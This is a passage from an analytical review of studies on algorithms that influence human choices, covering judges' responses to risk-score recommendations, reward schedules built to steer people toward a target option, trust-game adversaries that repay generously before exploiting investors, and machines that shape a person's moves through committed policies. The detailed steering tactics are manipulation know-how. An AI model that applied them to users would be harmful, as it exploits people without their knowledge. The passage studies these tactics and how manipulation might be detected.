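In the early 2000s, Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines for nonviolent felonies and sex offenses. For nonviolent offenders, a score below a cutoff came with a recommendation to divert the defendant from jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants just below the cutoff with those just above it, who were nearly identical apart from the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Judges still diverted fewer than half of the defendants recommended for diversion.

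Stevenson and Doleac cite a simulation in which replacing judges' pretrial detention decisions with an algorithm's could cut crime by up to 24 percent without increasing the jail population. Virginia's risk-score reform had no comparable effect. Nonviolent offenders had no net change in incarceration or sentence length relative to defendants whom the reform did not cover, because longer sentences for high scorers offset shorter ones for low scorers. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

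Judges' treatment of young defendants is part of the explanation. Age is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so young people tend to get high scores, but judges have traditionally regarded youth as a reason for leniency. Relative to older defendants, the reform raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points and their sentence length by 12 percent. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that these increases would have been 15 percentage points and 53 percent if judges had followed every recommendation.

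Racial gaps did not measurably change statewide, though the estimates could not rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' relative sentence lengths. Gaps grew in the courts that responded most to the scores. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were more likely to disregard a high score when the defendant was white. In the journal version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young defendants.

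### Kentucky adds a recommendation to an existing score

The PSA and Virginia's tool gave judges a prediction and a recommendation together. A reform in Kentucky added recommendations without changing the predictions. Judges there already received a risk level for each defendant. From June 2011, they also received a recommendation not to set money bail when the risk was low or moderate. High-risk cases came with no recommendation.

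*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) uses this reform to test two theories. If recommendations matter only because they inform judges about risk, the reform should have changed nothing. If they also protect judges from blame, judges should have become more lenient in low- and moderate-risk cases. A judge who follows the legislature's advice to release someone can share the blame with the legislature if that person later commits a crime.

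Albright compared the change in low- and moderate-risk cases with the change in high-risk cases. The recommendation raised the share of decisions without money bail by 10 to 15 percentage points, or about 50 percent. These figures imply that judges had set no money bail in roughly 20 to 30 percent of low- and moderate-risk cases before the reform, and that they still set it in most of them afterward. Albright also compared cases close to the cutoff between moderate and high risk, subtracting the gap that existed there before the reform, and found a similar relative effect.

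The recommendation also widened the gap in lenient decisions between Black and white defendants with the same risk score, mainly because judges with more Black defendants in their caseloads responded less to it. Suppose the recommendation raises lenient decisions by 15 percentage points in one county and 5 in another, for Black and white defendants alike. If 80 percent of white defendants and 40 percent of Black defendants are in the first county, lenient decisions rise by 13 points for white defendants and 9 for Black defendants.

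There is strong evidence that recommendations do more than inform judges about risk, but less direct evidence that they work through judges' concern about blame. Judges may also have deferred to the legislature or treated its advice as the new norm.

### When advice changes the cost of a mistake

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a judge who learns from a recommendation but also faces worse personal consequences for mistakes made by departing from it. These consequences may come from audits and public criticism. They may also be psychological, since people tend to feel losses more strongly than gains, and a judge may measure losses against what the recommended decision would have produced.

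Let w be the cost of detaining someone who would have behaved, r the cost of releasing someone who offends, and d the extra cost when that person was released against advice to detain. The judge releases a defendant against this advice only if the chance of an offense is at most:

w / (w + r + d)

With w = 1 and r = 2, a judge who does not fear blame (d = 0) releases defendants whose chance of offending is at most 1/3. With d = 3, the limit falls to 1/6, even though the judge's beliefs are the same.

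Suppose a tool recommends detaining 100 defendants. Fifty are medium-risk, with a 40 percent chance of offending if released, and 50 are high-risk, with an 80 percent chance. The judge sees only the recommendation and knows that 60 of the 100 would offend. The judge also forms an impression at the hearing that is right 80 percent of the time. The impression is reassuring for 32 of the 40 defendants who would not offend and 12 of the 60 who would. A defendant who makes a reassuring impression therefore has a 27 percent chance (12/44) of offending.

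A judge who fears blame detains these 44 people, whom a judge without that fear would release. The fearful judge therefore detains all 100, which makes the hearing irrelevant. Even the tool's designer, who in this model has the same values for w and r as the judge, would want less compliance than this.

Now suppose the tool gives no recommendation for medium-risk defendants, and the judge knows that no recommendation means medium risk. Of the 28 medium-risk defendants who make a reassuring impression, 4, or 14 percent, would offend. Either judge releases these 28 people because there is no advice to defy. Both still detain all the high-risk defendants, whose chance of offending is 50 percent even after a reassuring impression.

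| Tool's output | Cost of errors if judge does not fear blame | Cost of errors if judge fears blame |
|---|---|---|
| "Detain" for all 100 | 32 | 40 |
| "Detain" for high risk, no recommendation for medium risk | 24 | 24 |

(Costs count wrongful detentions and offenses, but not blame.)

The silence helps both judges because it distinguishes medium from high risk. It helps twice as much for the judge who fears blame, because it also lets that judge use the hearing. The binary recommendation is even worse than no advice here, because a judge told only that 60 percent of these defendants would offend would release the 44 and reduce the cost to 32.

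McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a tool with a neutral option can always be designed to do at least as well as the judge alone or the algorithm alone, whichever is better, provided that the neutral option carries no penalty of its own. This condition may fail if the public treats a withheld score as a warning. When the tool must choose between two recommendations, they advise that it give less often the one that judges follow too readily.

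Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated a similar rule from the Dane County data. They found that the court should provide the PSA's recommendation only when the scores for missing court and new crime are relatively high and the violence flag is on. But the estimated gain was small, about one fewer error per 100 cases.

Fear of blame can also steer the judge, which may help a designer who wants more detention than the judge does. A penalty for mistakes cannot give the designer full control, because a judge who is certain that a defendant will behave has no reason to fear releasing them. McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a flat penalty for any departure, right or wrong. In the example, a flat penalty above 1 point would make the judge detain even someone they knew to be harmless.

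### Why judges comply only in part

Judges may depart from recommendations because they have information the algorithm lacks, want a different outcome, distrust the tool or fear blame. Each reason calls for a different response from the designer. To make use of judges' private information, a court should leave room for departures, but it might add penalties if the problem is that judges' goals differ from its own.

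Kentucky provides the best evidence on blame because the advice changed while the predictions did not. Virginia's sex-offense tool offers a further hint. It authorized only longer sentences, and only for high scorers, yet incarceration rates and sentence lengths for sex offenders fell overall. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that low scores may have protected lenient judges from political attack. Interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, reported in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), indicate that judges also selectively cited risk scores to justify punitive pretrial decisions under public scrutiny.

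Fear of blame can lead judges to depart from a risk score's advice as well as to follow it. Judges may face criticism when a defendant they release later commits a crime, but they will rarely be proved wrong for detaining someone, because nobody sees what that person would have done if released. This could explain why Utah judges so often imposed cash bail against the PSA's advice. But they may simply have put more weight on public safety, and the two motives cannot be distinguished from their decisions alone.

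Differences in goals are clearest in Virginia, where judges were systematically lenient toward young defendants. Private information does not easily explain this leniency, because the defendant's age was available to both the judge and the algorithm. Judges could have doubted that youth predicts reoffending, but a difference in goals is more likely, given the long legal tradition of treating young people as less culpable.

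If judges had useful private information, their departures from the PSA would tend to turn out right. The Dane County results show little sign of this, since seeing the PSA did not make commissioners better at overriding it correctly. In Utah, judges decided from paper files without a hearing, so they could not have relied on a defendant's manner in court. But they did read the arresting officer's affidavit, which the PSA does not use, so they could still have had relevant information that was not in the score.

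Distrust is the hardest to isolate. Virginia judges may have used the scores less over time because they lost trust in them, or because they learned that the scores added little to what they already knew. Even a model that Stevenson and Doleac built themselves explained less than 3 percent of the variation in reoffending. A judge who gives little weight to a weak predictor may distrust it or may be applying Bayes' rule correctly, and the decisions would look the same.

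## Reward schedules that push people toward one option

An algorithm can steer people by controlling when their choices are rewarded. This differs from giving judges a risk score, which they know is advice and can ignore. Several experiments have tested steering through reward timing, using a task in which the algorithm cannot simply reward the target option more.

### Equal rewards, unequal timing

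*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) announced a competition to steer people's choices in the following task. A participant chooses between two options 100 times, and each choice earns either a small reward or nothing. Before each choice, an algorithm assigns a reward to one option, both or neither. The participant learns only whether the chosen option had a reward. Over the 100 trials, the algorithm must assign exactly 25 rewards to each option. The goal is to make the participant pick one option, the target, as often as possible. The algorithm's score is the target share, the percentage of trials on which people pick the target.

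The limit prevents the algorithm from rewarding the target every time and the other option never, so neither option is better overall. Someone who always picks the same option earns 25 rewards, and someone who tosses a coin before each choice earns 25 on average. Dan and Loewenstein compare the designer's problem to scheduling only a few interesting speakers so that students keep coming to a weekly seminar all year.

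Timing matters because people learn nothing from a reward they never see. Suppose a participant picks the target 90 percent of the time in 50 trials and half the time in another 50, for a total of 70 target picks. The algorithm assigns a reward to both options on 25 of the trials in the 90 percent group. On average, the participant collects 22.5 of the target's rewards and 2.5 of the other option's. The participant is therefore rewarded on 32 percent of target picks (22.5 / 70) but only 8 percent of picks of the other option (2.5 / 30). This gives the participant good reason to think the target is better, even though the algorithm assigned both options the same rewards.

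There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ ways to fix the rewards in advance, and a designer with a model of how people learn can search for one that works well. Dan and Loewenstein demonstrated this on simulated people who chose between the two options using Q-learning, the trial-and-error rule that Calvano and colleagues used for their message-sending program.

| Schedule | Target share if fixed in advance | Target share if adjusted after each choice |
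|---|---|---|
| Built for Q-learning | 64% | 70% |
| Built for a different model of choice, CATIE | 53% | 52% |
| Target's rewards first, other option's last | 55% | – |

The last row is a rule of thumb that relies on the strength of first impressions. It did better than the schedules built for the wrong model, so a designer who is mistaken about how people learn may gain nothing from deriving a schedule mathematically.

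### An adversary trained on a model of people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, estimated a learning rule from data instead of assuming one. They first fitted a recurrent neural network, a program that carries an internal state from one step to the next, to the choices of 484 people who had done the task under ordinary schedules. After each trial, the network updated this state using the person's choice and reward, then calculated the probability that the person would pick each option next. Training adjusted the network until it gave high probabilities to the choices people had made.

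Dezfouli and colleagues then froze this network and trained a second program, the adversary, to exploit it, because training on real people would have required far too many sessions. On each trial, the adversary received the network's internal state and predictions, the trial number, and the number of rewards already assigned to each option. It could assign a reward to the target, the other option, both or neither, and it scored a point whenever the simulated person chose the target. Over hundreds of thousands of training steps, it learned which assignments raised its total score, even when the benefit came many trials later. The software blocked any reward beyond the 25th for each option and forced the adversary to assign any remaining rewards when trials were running short.

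In the last step, the adversary was tested on real people. The network updated its state from each person's choices instead of making its own, and the adversary used that state to set the next rewards. The 157 online workers chose the target on an average of 70 percent of trials.

The adversary had achieved 76.4 percent against the network. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people who supplied the training data may have differed from those who faced the adversary. They also warn that this kind of model can predict poorly when an adversary creates situations absent from the training data.

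In simulations, the adversary began by rewarding the target repeatedly. Once the simulated person had settled on the target, it assigned rewards to the other option, where they went unclaimed. It also spaced out the target's rewards to save some for later, and briefly made them more frequent if the person chose the other option. One simulated person tended to try the other option once and return to the target if it brought no reward. The adversary left that first try unrewarded, then assigned a reward to the other option on the next trial, when the person had gone back to the target.

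These tactics depend on how the person learns. An adversary trained in the same way against Q-learners achieved 73 percent against them but only 58 percent against the network trained on human choices. The adversary built for people achieved 55 percent against simulated Q-learners. Dezfouli and colleagues did not test a mismatched adversary on people, but the simulations suggest that most of the steering depended on an accurate model of the person. Xu and Dean's adviser also depends on knowing the loan officer's curve.

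### Inducing mistakes and building trust

The same method can induce mistakes as well as preferences. In a second experiment, participants saw 350 shapes one at a time and had to press the space bar for 90% of them and not press it for the rest. The adversary controlled only the order of the shapes and received no information about participants' responses. The 139 people who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

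The adversary placed more of the "hold back" shapes late in the task, when people were more likely to press by mistake. It could not save them all for the end, because people would then have needed to stay alert only briefly. The effect was statistically clear but small, at about two extra errors in 350 trials.

The third experiment was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a human investor received 20 units and chose how much to send to the adversary, which played the trustee. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the trustee returned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of it. Dezfouli and colleagues first recorded how 232 people invested when repayments were random. People generally invested more after a generous repayment. The researchers then trained two adversaries on a model of this behaviour.

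One adversary played the trustee and maximised its own earnings. It repaid generously at first, then cut repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. If an investor sent very little early on, the adversary returned up to 75 percent to encourage larger investments. It played against 209 people and earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random.

The other adversary tried to equalise the two players' total earnings. If the investor sends 10 units, the trustee receives 30, and returning 10 leaves both with 20. But an investor who sends only 4 keeps 16 while the trustee receives 12, so no repayment can close the gap. The adversary therefore made large repayments early to encourage investment and later repaid in proportion to what it received. With 155 people, it produced a significantly smaller gap in earnings than either the selfish adversary or random repayment.

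Building trust served both goals, so an investor could not have told from a generous first repayment which adversary they were facing.

### The Choice Engineering Competition

Dan and Loewenstein's competition tested schedules from several research teams on 3,521 online workers, who earned 40 cents for taking part and one cent per reward. Each worker faced a single schedule, and the organisers assigned more people to the schedules that were performing best. In the static track, teams fixed the rewards in advance. In the dynamic track, they submitted programs that could respond to each participant's choices. The competition led to two papers in *Nature Communications* in 2025, which reached different conclusions.

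*Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025), the organisers' paper, concludes that quantitative models steer people most effectively. According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the best schedule used CATIE (Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia and Exploration), a model that Ori Plonsky designed with Ido Erev. In this model, people judge an option by what it paid after similar recent results, follow apparent trends, repeat their last choice and sometimes explore. A designer can simulate the model under many possible schedules and choose the one that yields the highest share of choices for the target option.

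The other paper, *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025), describes RaCaS, short for Regularity as Carrot and Stick. Its designers thought that people find a predictable pattern attractive even when it brings no additional reward. One of them recounts in *Behind RaCaS* that the idea came from informal tests of their static schedules, in which colleagues kept saying they had worked out the task's logic.

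RaCaS gives the target a simple pattern that changes during the session:

| Trials | The target pays on |
|---|---|
| 1–11 | every second choice of it |
| 12–25 | every third |
| 26–40 | every fourth |
| 41–60 | every fifth |
| 61–80 | every fourth |
| 81–100 | every third |

The pattern stops when the participant tries the non-target option and resumes once they commit to the target again. After ten unrewarded choices in a row, the algorithm makes rewards easier to get.

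RaCaS assigns a reward to the non-target option only on trials when the target also has one, or near the end of the session. A participant who has counted four unrewarded choices and expects a reward on the fifth has little reason to switch. The participant stays with the target, gets the expected reward and never learns that the other option would have given one too.

The team entered two slightly different versions, which achieved target shares of 70.4 and 69.2 percent. The combined average of 69.8 percent was higher than that of any other entry in either track.

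### Models against psychological principles

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues conclude that designers can turn a qualitative understanding of people into an effective algorithm, and that models which consider only learning from rewards may be incomplete. Dan and colleagues, who organised the competition, conclude that quantitative models work best. The two conclusions most likely differ because the organisers' conclusion concerns the static track, while Shani-Narkiss and colleagues entered their algorithm, RaCaS, in the dynamic one.

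The difference in tracks makes it hard to attribute RaCaS's lead to psychology. In the statistical comparisons reported by Shani-Narkiss and colleagues, the best static schedule scored about 65 percent, roughly 5 points below RaCaS. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, letting a schedule respond to each choice added 6 points with no change in the underlying model. RaCaS's lead could therefore come from adapting to the participant rather than from its regular pattern.

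A fairer comparison would be with a quantitative method that also adapts, such as Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary. It achieved 70 percent, almost identical to RaCaS's result on the same task. The two groups of participants were different, so the match is only suggestive, but it gives no sign that either approach has an advantage.

The evidence from the static track is also less decisive than the organisers' conclusion implies. Hebrew University says that the CATIE schedule significantly outperformed schedules built on Q-learning or intuition alone. But *Behind RaCaS* reports that its team's best static schedule reached about 64 percent, which was not significantly different from the winner's result. That schedule used rules of thumb, such as placing the target's rewards early and hiding the other option's rewards just after the participant had won. CATIE may have beaten the intuitive schedules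 as a group without clearly beating the best of them.

The designers of RaCaS also relied partly on data, as someone fitting a model does, because they adjusted it through repeated pretests. In practice, the methods may differ most clearly in the work they require. Dezfouli and colleagues' method needs hundreds of recorded sessions but no theory of what attracts people, while RaCaS needed a good idea and a few colleagues willing to help.

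### What steered participants lost

RaCaS participants collected about 25.4 rewards on average, statistically indistinguishable from the 25 they would earn by tossing a coin. Under many schedules, people can do much better by switching at the right times to collect rewards from both options. Participants who faced the other algorithms earned about 29 to 30 cents on average, so the most effective steering also left people with some of the lowest earnings.

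About three quarters of the rewards that RaCaS participants found came from the target option, which gave them a misleading picture. They tried the other option less and less, so the algorithm had more chances to assign that option's rewards where participants would not see them. When they tried it, they often found nothing and had even less reason to return.

Within the RaCaS group, participants who chose the target option 40 to 60 percent of the time earned an average of 28 rewards, compared with 24.6 for the others. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues attribute the difference to a reluctance to explore, particularly in the final trials, when the other option often had many rewards left. The comparison is correlational, though, and people who explored more may also have been more attentive.

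These losses amount to a few cents, and the participants had no prior reason to prefer either option. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues contrast their large effect with a meta-analysis that found almost no average effect of nudges after correcting for unpublished results. But nudges usually compete with habits and real preferences, which this task was designed to exclude.

*Designing Rewards for Rewarding Designs* (2026) offers some evidence on how rewards affect people who have a goal of their own. Participants designed chairs for an assigned purpose while receiving scores. They kept improving their designs for that purpose even when the scores were unrelated to it. Their designs changed about twice as much in response to scores that matched the purpose as in response to unrelated scores. Rewards may therefore have much less influence on a loan officer who cares about repayment than on someone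 who only wants the rewards.

Participants also varied widely around these averages. Some RaCaS participants chose the target almost every time, while others were nearly indifferent or preferred the other option. A target share of 70 percent is 20 points above chance, but it still means that 30 choices in 100 went against the algorithm. None of these algorithms had full control in Xu and Dean's sense, because they could not guarantee any particular choice.

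### Whether the participants were strategic

The participants tried to earn money and learned from experience, so they resembled strategic decision-makers in some ways. Many RaCaS participants probably went further and looked for the rule behind the rewards. But they were not told that an algorithm was trying to influence them or that each option had 25 rewards. They adapted to the rewards without considering why the algorithm had placed them there.

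In that respect they behaved more like people following a fixed rule that involves learning. Dezfouli and colleagues' results support this. Their network learned from people's choices under ordinary schedules, yet it predicted choices under an adversary well enough to steer them. If participants had recognised the adversary and changed how they learned, the network's predictions should have been worse.

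A participant who knew the rules could prevent steering by tossing a coin before each choice. The expected target share would then be 50 percent whatever the algorithm did, and the participant would earn 25 rewards on average, about what RaCaS participants earned while being steered. Against RaCaS in particular, a better plan would be to switch to the non-target option near the end and collect its leftover rewards. This plan would fail against an algorithm designed to counter it by using up those rewards earlier.

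People can become unpredictable when being predictable makes them lose. In *Characterizing human random-sequence generation in competitive and non-competitive environments* (Wong, Merholz and Maoz, 2021), students played rock-paper-scissors against a computer that looked for patterns in their moves. Their sequences became statistically indistinguishable from computer-generated random ones. Warning some students about the computer's strategy did not make their play more random.

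That finding may understate the value of a warning. Wong and colleagues excluded 12 participants whose sequences were statistical outliers, 10 of whom had received no warning. If those students had failed to work out how to play, a warning might have helped people like them.

In rock-paper-scissors, a predictable player keeps losing and can learn from it. Under RaCaS, a predictable player keeps getting the rewards they expect, so they don't see what they are losing. This fits the observation in *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement* that people are more likely to be predictable when nobody threatens to exploit them. A warning could therefore matter more in the reward task than it did in Wong and colleagues' game, but neither the competition nor Dezfouli and colleagues' experiments tested one.

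Suspicion might also be too weak to protect people. In *Disinformation elicits learning biases* (Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran, 2026), 204 participants chose between options and received reports of the results from three computerised sources. Participants knew that the first source's reports were always true, the second's were true 75 percent of the time and the third's were true only half the time, which is no better than chance. They learned most from the first source, as they should have, but they were still somewhat more likely to repeat a choice after good news from the third. With both unreliable sources, they learned from good news but showed no clear sign of learning from bad news.

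Discounting false reports would not help participants against the reward schedules, because every reward they saw was real. They would need to consider which rewards they were not seeing. *The rational use of causal inference to guide reinforcement learning* shows that people can reason about hidden interference. In a game where unseen characters sometimes changed the results, 90 participants blamed bad outcomes most often on a character called the Robber. Someone who suspected a similar adversary might treat an unrewarded attempt at the other option as weak evidence against it and try again, which would make RaCaS's rewards harder to hide.

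### Detecting a manipulated schedule

If people cannot see the missing rewards, an outside auditor may have to look for the manipulation. In *Attractor Inversion* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), George, Iyer and colleagues propose a way to detect it from records of users' behaviour. They fit a recurrent network to each user's choices and rewards. The network has only four internal units, so it is small enough to analyse mathematically.

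An auditor then calculates how the network's preference would change if the user kept picking the first option and never got a reward. After enough repetitions, the preference settles at a stable value, called a fixed point. Someone who learns from experience should start to lose interest in an option that is never rewarded. If the fixed point lies outside the range found among users of ordinary schedules, the auditor flags it as possible evidence of manipulation.

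In the two-option task, this value rose from −0.24 under ordinary schedules to 1.11 under an adversary. If this value is read as the log odds of picking the same option again, the probability of doing so rose from about 44 to 75 percent. In effect, the adversary trained people to repeat a choice without being rewarded for it. George and colleagues found a similar reversal in the task where people either press or hold back. But Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary caused only about two extra errors in that task, so a large change in the fitted network may correspond to a small change in behaviour.

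George and colleagues also claim to predict who is susceptible before any manipulation starts. The fixed point under ordinary conditions had a correlation of −0.60 with susceptibility, accounting for about 36 percent of the variation between people. They classify 36 percent of participants as resistant and say these people were close to indifferent at the start.

The strength of this prediction depends on how George and colleagues measured susceptibility. If they measured it as the change from a person's starting value, it would correlate negatively with that starting value even if the starting value didn't predict where the person ended up. In that case, the slope would be −1, and they report −0.86. Anyone who started unusually high would have less room to rise, and random errors in the starting value would add to the effect. A convincing test would predict people's later target shares from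 their earlier behaviour, using people whose data wasn't used to build the method.

An unusual fixed point also does not prove that anyone intended to manipulate the user. A person may keep choosing an unrewarding option because it was reliable in the past or because they like it for reasons the records omit. An auditor who could also see the unclaimed rewards could run a more direct test by checking whether the other option's rewards tend to fall on trials when the user is unlikely to choose it. Normally, only the system's operator has that information. The operator also has the records needed to predict susceptibility, and could use them to choose whom to target.

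## Machines that steer people through their own moves

The reward schedules worked on people who did not know that an algorithm was timing their rewards to influence them. An algorithm can also steer someone by playing a game with them, because its moves change which choice is best for them. This can work even on someone who always responds optimally, as long as the algorithm can commit in advance to how it will react.

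### Announcing a policy instead of a move

In the lending game with follow-up staff, the algorithm could average almost 2.5 points by committing to follow up on slightly more than half of loans. It can do better if it assigns the staff after the officer decides. It could commit to following up on 1 percent of approved loans and on every rejected application, where follow-up wastes the staff's time. The officer would then get 0 for rejecting and an average of 0.01 for approving, so the officer would approve. The algorithm would average 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × 3 = 2.99, just below its maximum of 3.

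When the algorithm commits to a policy like this, the interaction becomes a reverse Stackelberg game. The policy relies on a threat, and the algorithm would lose a point by carrying it out, so the policy works only if the officer believes the algorithm has to follow through.

Chasnov and colleagues draw on a 1981 paper by Yu-Chi Ho, Peter Luh and R. Muralidharan, which introduced incentive controllability. A game is incentive-controllable if some policy makes the leader's favourite outcome the follower's best response. The leader needs enough influence over the follower's payoffs to do this. For example, if rejecting always gave the officer 1 point, no policy could secure approvals without follow-up.

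### A game against a hidden machine

Chasnov and colleagues tested such policies on people recruited online. Participants moved a cursor left or right to keep a bar on the screen as small as possible. The bar's height showed their cost, which also depended on the moves of a machine they could not see. The cursor's position, h, ran from −1 at the left edge of the window to 1 at the right edge, and the machine's move, m, was also a number. The two costs were:

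Person: h²/2 + 7m²/30 − hm/3 + 2h/15 − 22m/75 + 12/125

Machine: m²/2 + h² − hm

The machine's cost equals (m − h)²/2 + h²/2. It is lowest when the machine matches the person and the person stays at the centre, so the machine's optimum is h = 0 and m = 0. The person's optimum is h = 0.1 and m = 0.7, where the bar disappears.

At the Nash equilibrium, each side plays its best response to the other's move, treating that move as fixed. The person's best response is h = m/3 − 2/15, and the machine's is m = h. Both equations hold only when h = m = −0.2.

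A person who leads can take into account that the machine will copy the cursor. Substituting m = h into the person's cost gives 0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096, which is lowest at h = 0.2. This is the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium. The formulas give these costs for the main outcomes:

| Outcome | Person's move | Machine's move | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
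| Machine commits to its best fixed move | −0.16 | −0.08 | 0.108 | 0.016 |
| Person leads and machine copies | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Each side correctly predicts how the other reacts | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine commits to its best policy | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
| Person's optimum | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.185 |

### How a straight line moves the person to the centre

The machine cannot reach its optimum by simply playing m = 0, because the person's best response would be to move to −0.13. It can get there with a policy of the form m = Lh, where the slope L determines how strongly the machine reacts to the cursor. The person's cost under this policy is:

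(1/2 + 7L²/30 − L/3)h² + (2/15 − 22L/75)h + 12/125

At L = 5/11, the middle term is zero. The remaining cost is about 0.4h² + 0.096, which is lowest at h = 0, so the person's best response is to stay at the centre.

The slope makes two effects cancel. Starting from the centre, moving the cursor to the right directly raises the person's cost by 2/15 per unit. But the machine also moves right in response, which lowers the person's cost by 22/75 for each unit it moves. When the machine moves 5/11 as far as the cursor, the decrease offsets the increase. For a small move to the left, both effects reverse and still cancel.

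The same method works for almost any other pair of moves in this game. The machine draws a line through the target and chooses the slope at which the two effects cancel there. The method generally fails only where a small change in the machine's move has no effect on the person's cost, because the machine then cannot offset the person's own incentive to move.

The method also shows that a machine can steer a rational person through a policy that determines which options are available. The person still chooses the best of those options. In the experiment, the person could not change the policy directly or play without the machine.

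### Three ways for the machine to adapt

Chasnov and colleagues ran three experiments with this game, each with 20 new participants. They compared the participants' median moves with the predicted outcomes.

In the first experiment, the machine adjusted its move within each 40-second trial. At every step, it moved a fraction α of the way from its current position toward the cursor. The researchers tried seven values of α in random order. With α = 0 the machine stayed at −0.2, and with α = 1 it copied the cursor immediately.

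At the slowest rate, participants stayed near the Nash equilibrium. Their moves differed significantly from 0.2 but not from −0.2 (P = 0.20). At the fastest rate, they moved to the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium, and their moves differed significantly from −0.2 but not from 0.2 (P = 0.49). The predicted change lowers the person's cost from 0.144 to 0.080 and leaves the machine's at 0.020, so only the person benefits from the machine's quicker reactions.

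In the second experiment, the machine estimated how the person would react to its moves. It played m = Lh for one 20-second trial, then added a small constant to the policy for the next. To estimate the reaction, it divided the change in the person's median move by the change in its own. It then switched to the slope L that would be best if that reaction stayed the same, and repeated the process ten times.

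This raised the machine's cost. At the starting slope of 1, the person should in theory move 0.2 units left for every unit that the machine moves right. The machine's cost falls as the person moves back toward the centre, so it calculates that it should react more strongly, with a slope of 1.17. But the person responds to the steeper policy by moving farther right, from 0.20 to 0.24, and the machine's cost rises from 0.020 to about 0.031.

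If the process continues, it approaches what economists call a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium, where each side is right about how the other reacts. By the last round, participants' moves had shifted significantly away from the Stackelberg equilibrium but were still significantly short of the consistent one. The slopes of the two sides' policies came closer and did not differ significantly from the predicted values. The change left participants better off and the machine worse off.

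In the third experiment, the machine adjusted the slope of its policy by trial and error. It played one slope for a trial and a slightly different one for the next, measured its own cost in each, and moved the slope in the direction that lowered the cost. It did not need to know the person's cost or model their reactions. In theory, the person's best position falls from 0.20 at a slope of 1 to 0.09 at a slope of 0.7, and reaches 0 at a slope of 5/11.

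Participants' moves shifted from the Stackelberg equilibrium toward the machine's optimum. Between those two points, the person's predicted cost rises from 0.080 to 0.096, while the machine's falls from 0.020 to 0. Chasnov and colleagues describe this as a gain at the human's expense, which is correct relative to the Stackelberg equilibrium, but the person is also better off than at the Nash equilibrium.

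There is strong evidence that participants moved toward the target, but weaker evidence that they reached it. Their final moves differed significantly from the Stackelberg equilibrium, but not quite significantly from the machine's optimum (P = 0.07). The machine's final slope was still significantly steeper than 5/11. Participants' average final move was 0.7 standard deviations from the target, which would be a significant difference with 20 people. The reported test statistics correspond to about ten observations, and the paper does not explain why.

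In further experiments, the machine also steered people toward its optimum when it started from a slope of 0, when the researchers placed its optimum at nine different points, and when the costs had a different mathematical form. In the last few rounds of the first two experiments, the range covering the middle half of participants' moves included the target. The machine could therefore choose roughly where a group would end up, but it did not fully control any one person's moves.

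### The side that holds still leads

Participants in these experiments could have succeeded without thinking about the machine, just by moving the cursor until the bar stopped shrinking. This makes them strategic in a limited sense, because they found the best response to the current policy but did not try to influence the next one.

They also had little reason to suspect a problem. Across all the experiments, with both kinds of cost, the median participant rated their performance at −6 on a scale from −10 (perfect) to 10 (failure). Participants who had made the bar as small as the policy allowed could not see that it would be smaller under another policy.

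The machine gained in the third experiment because it kept each policy fixed while the person adapted, although neither side announced anything. Holding a policy for 20 seconds is a long enough commitment if the person can find the best response in that time. The fast machine in the first experiment lacked this advantage because it adjusted to wherever the person settled.

A participant in the third experiment could take the lead by holding the cursor at 0.2 in every trial, whatever the bar did. The machine's cost would then be 0.04 × (L²/2 − L + 1), which is lowest when L = 1, so the machine would settle close to that slope and keep copying the cursor. The participant's cost would stay near 0.080 instead of rising to 0.096. Holding still would be a mistake within some trials, but it would prevent the machine from learning a policy that makes the participant worse off.

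A leader that commits first still has to choose the right policy. In the second experiment the machine also held each policy for a full trial, but it assumed the person's reaction would stay the same under the next policy. In the third experiment the machine judged each policy by the result after the person had responded.

Chasnov and colleagues suggest that people could reduce the machine's advantage by reasoning about policies too. The machine could then reason at an even higher level, and so on without end. They did not see this happen, possibly because both sides had limited ability to compute.

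The information people see can also affect whether they lead. *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared two displays in a similar game, with 30 participants in each version. One display showed only the participant's current cost, as the size of a circle. The other showed a grid of shaded dots around the cursor, where lighter dots marked nearby positions with lower costs. Faster adaptation by the machine again shifted people toward the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium, but the grid shifted them back toward the Nash equilibrium, which was worse for them.

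The likely reason is that the grid calculated nearby costs as if the machine would stay where it was. In Chasnov and colleagues' game, for example, a person at 0.2 whose machine copies the cursor has a cost of 0.080. A grid of this kind would show a lower cost, 0.058, at 0.1. But when the person moves there, the machine follows and the cost rises to 0.084. A person who saw only the current cost would discover the increase by trying the move.

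### Steering someone who learns gradually

A loan officer who deals with the same algorithm for months may learn more slowly than someone watching a bar. The economists Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho introduced a model of this kind of learning in 1999, called experience-weighted attraction. The learner keeps a score for each option and tends to choose options with higher scores. After each round, the learner updates the chosen option's score based on what it earned and the other scores based on what those options would have earned, though the learner may give these hypothetical earnings less weight.

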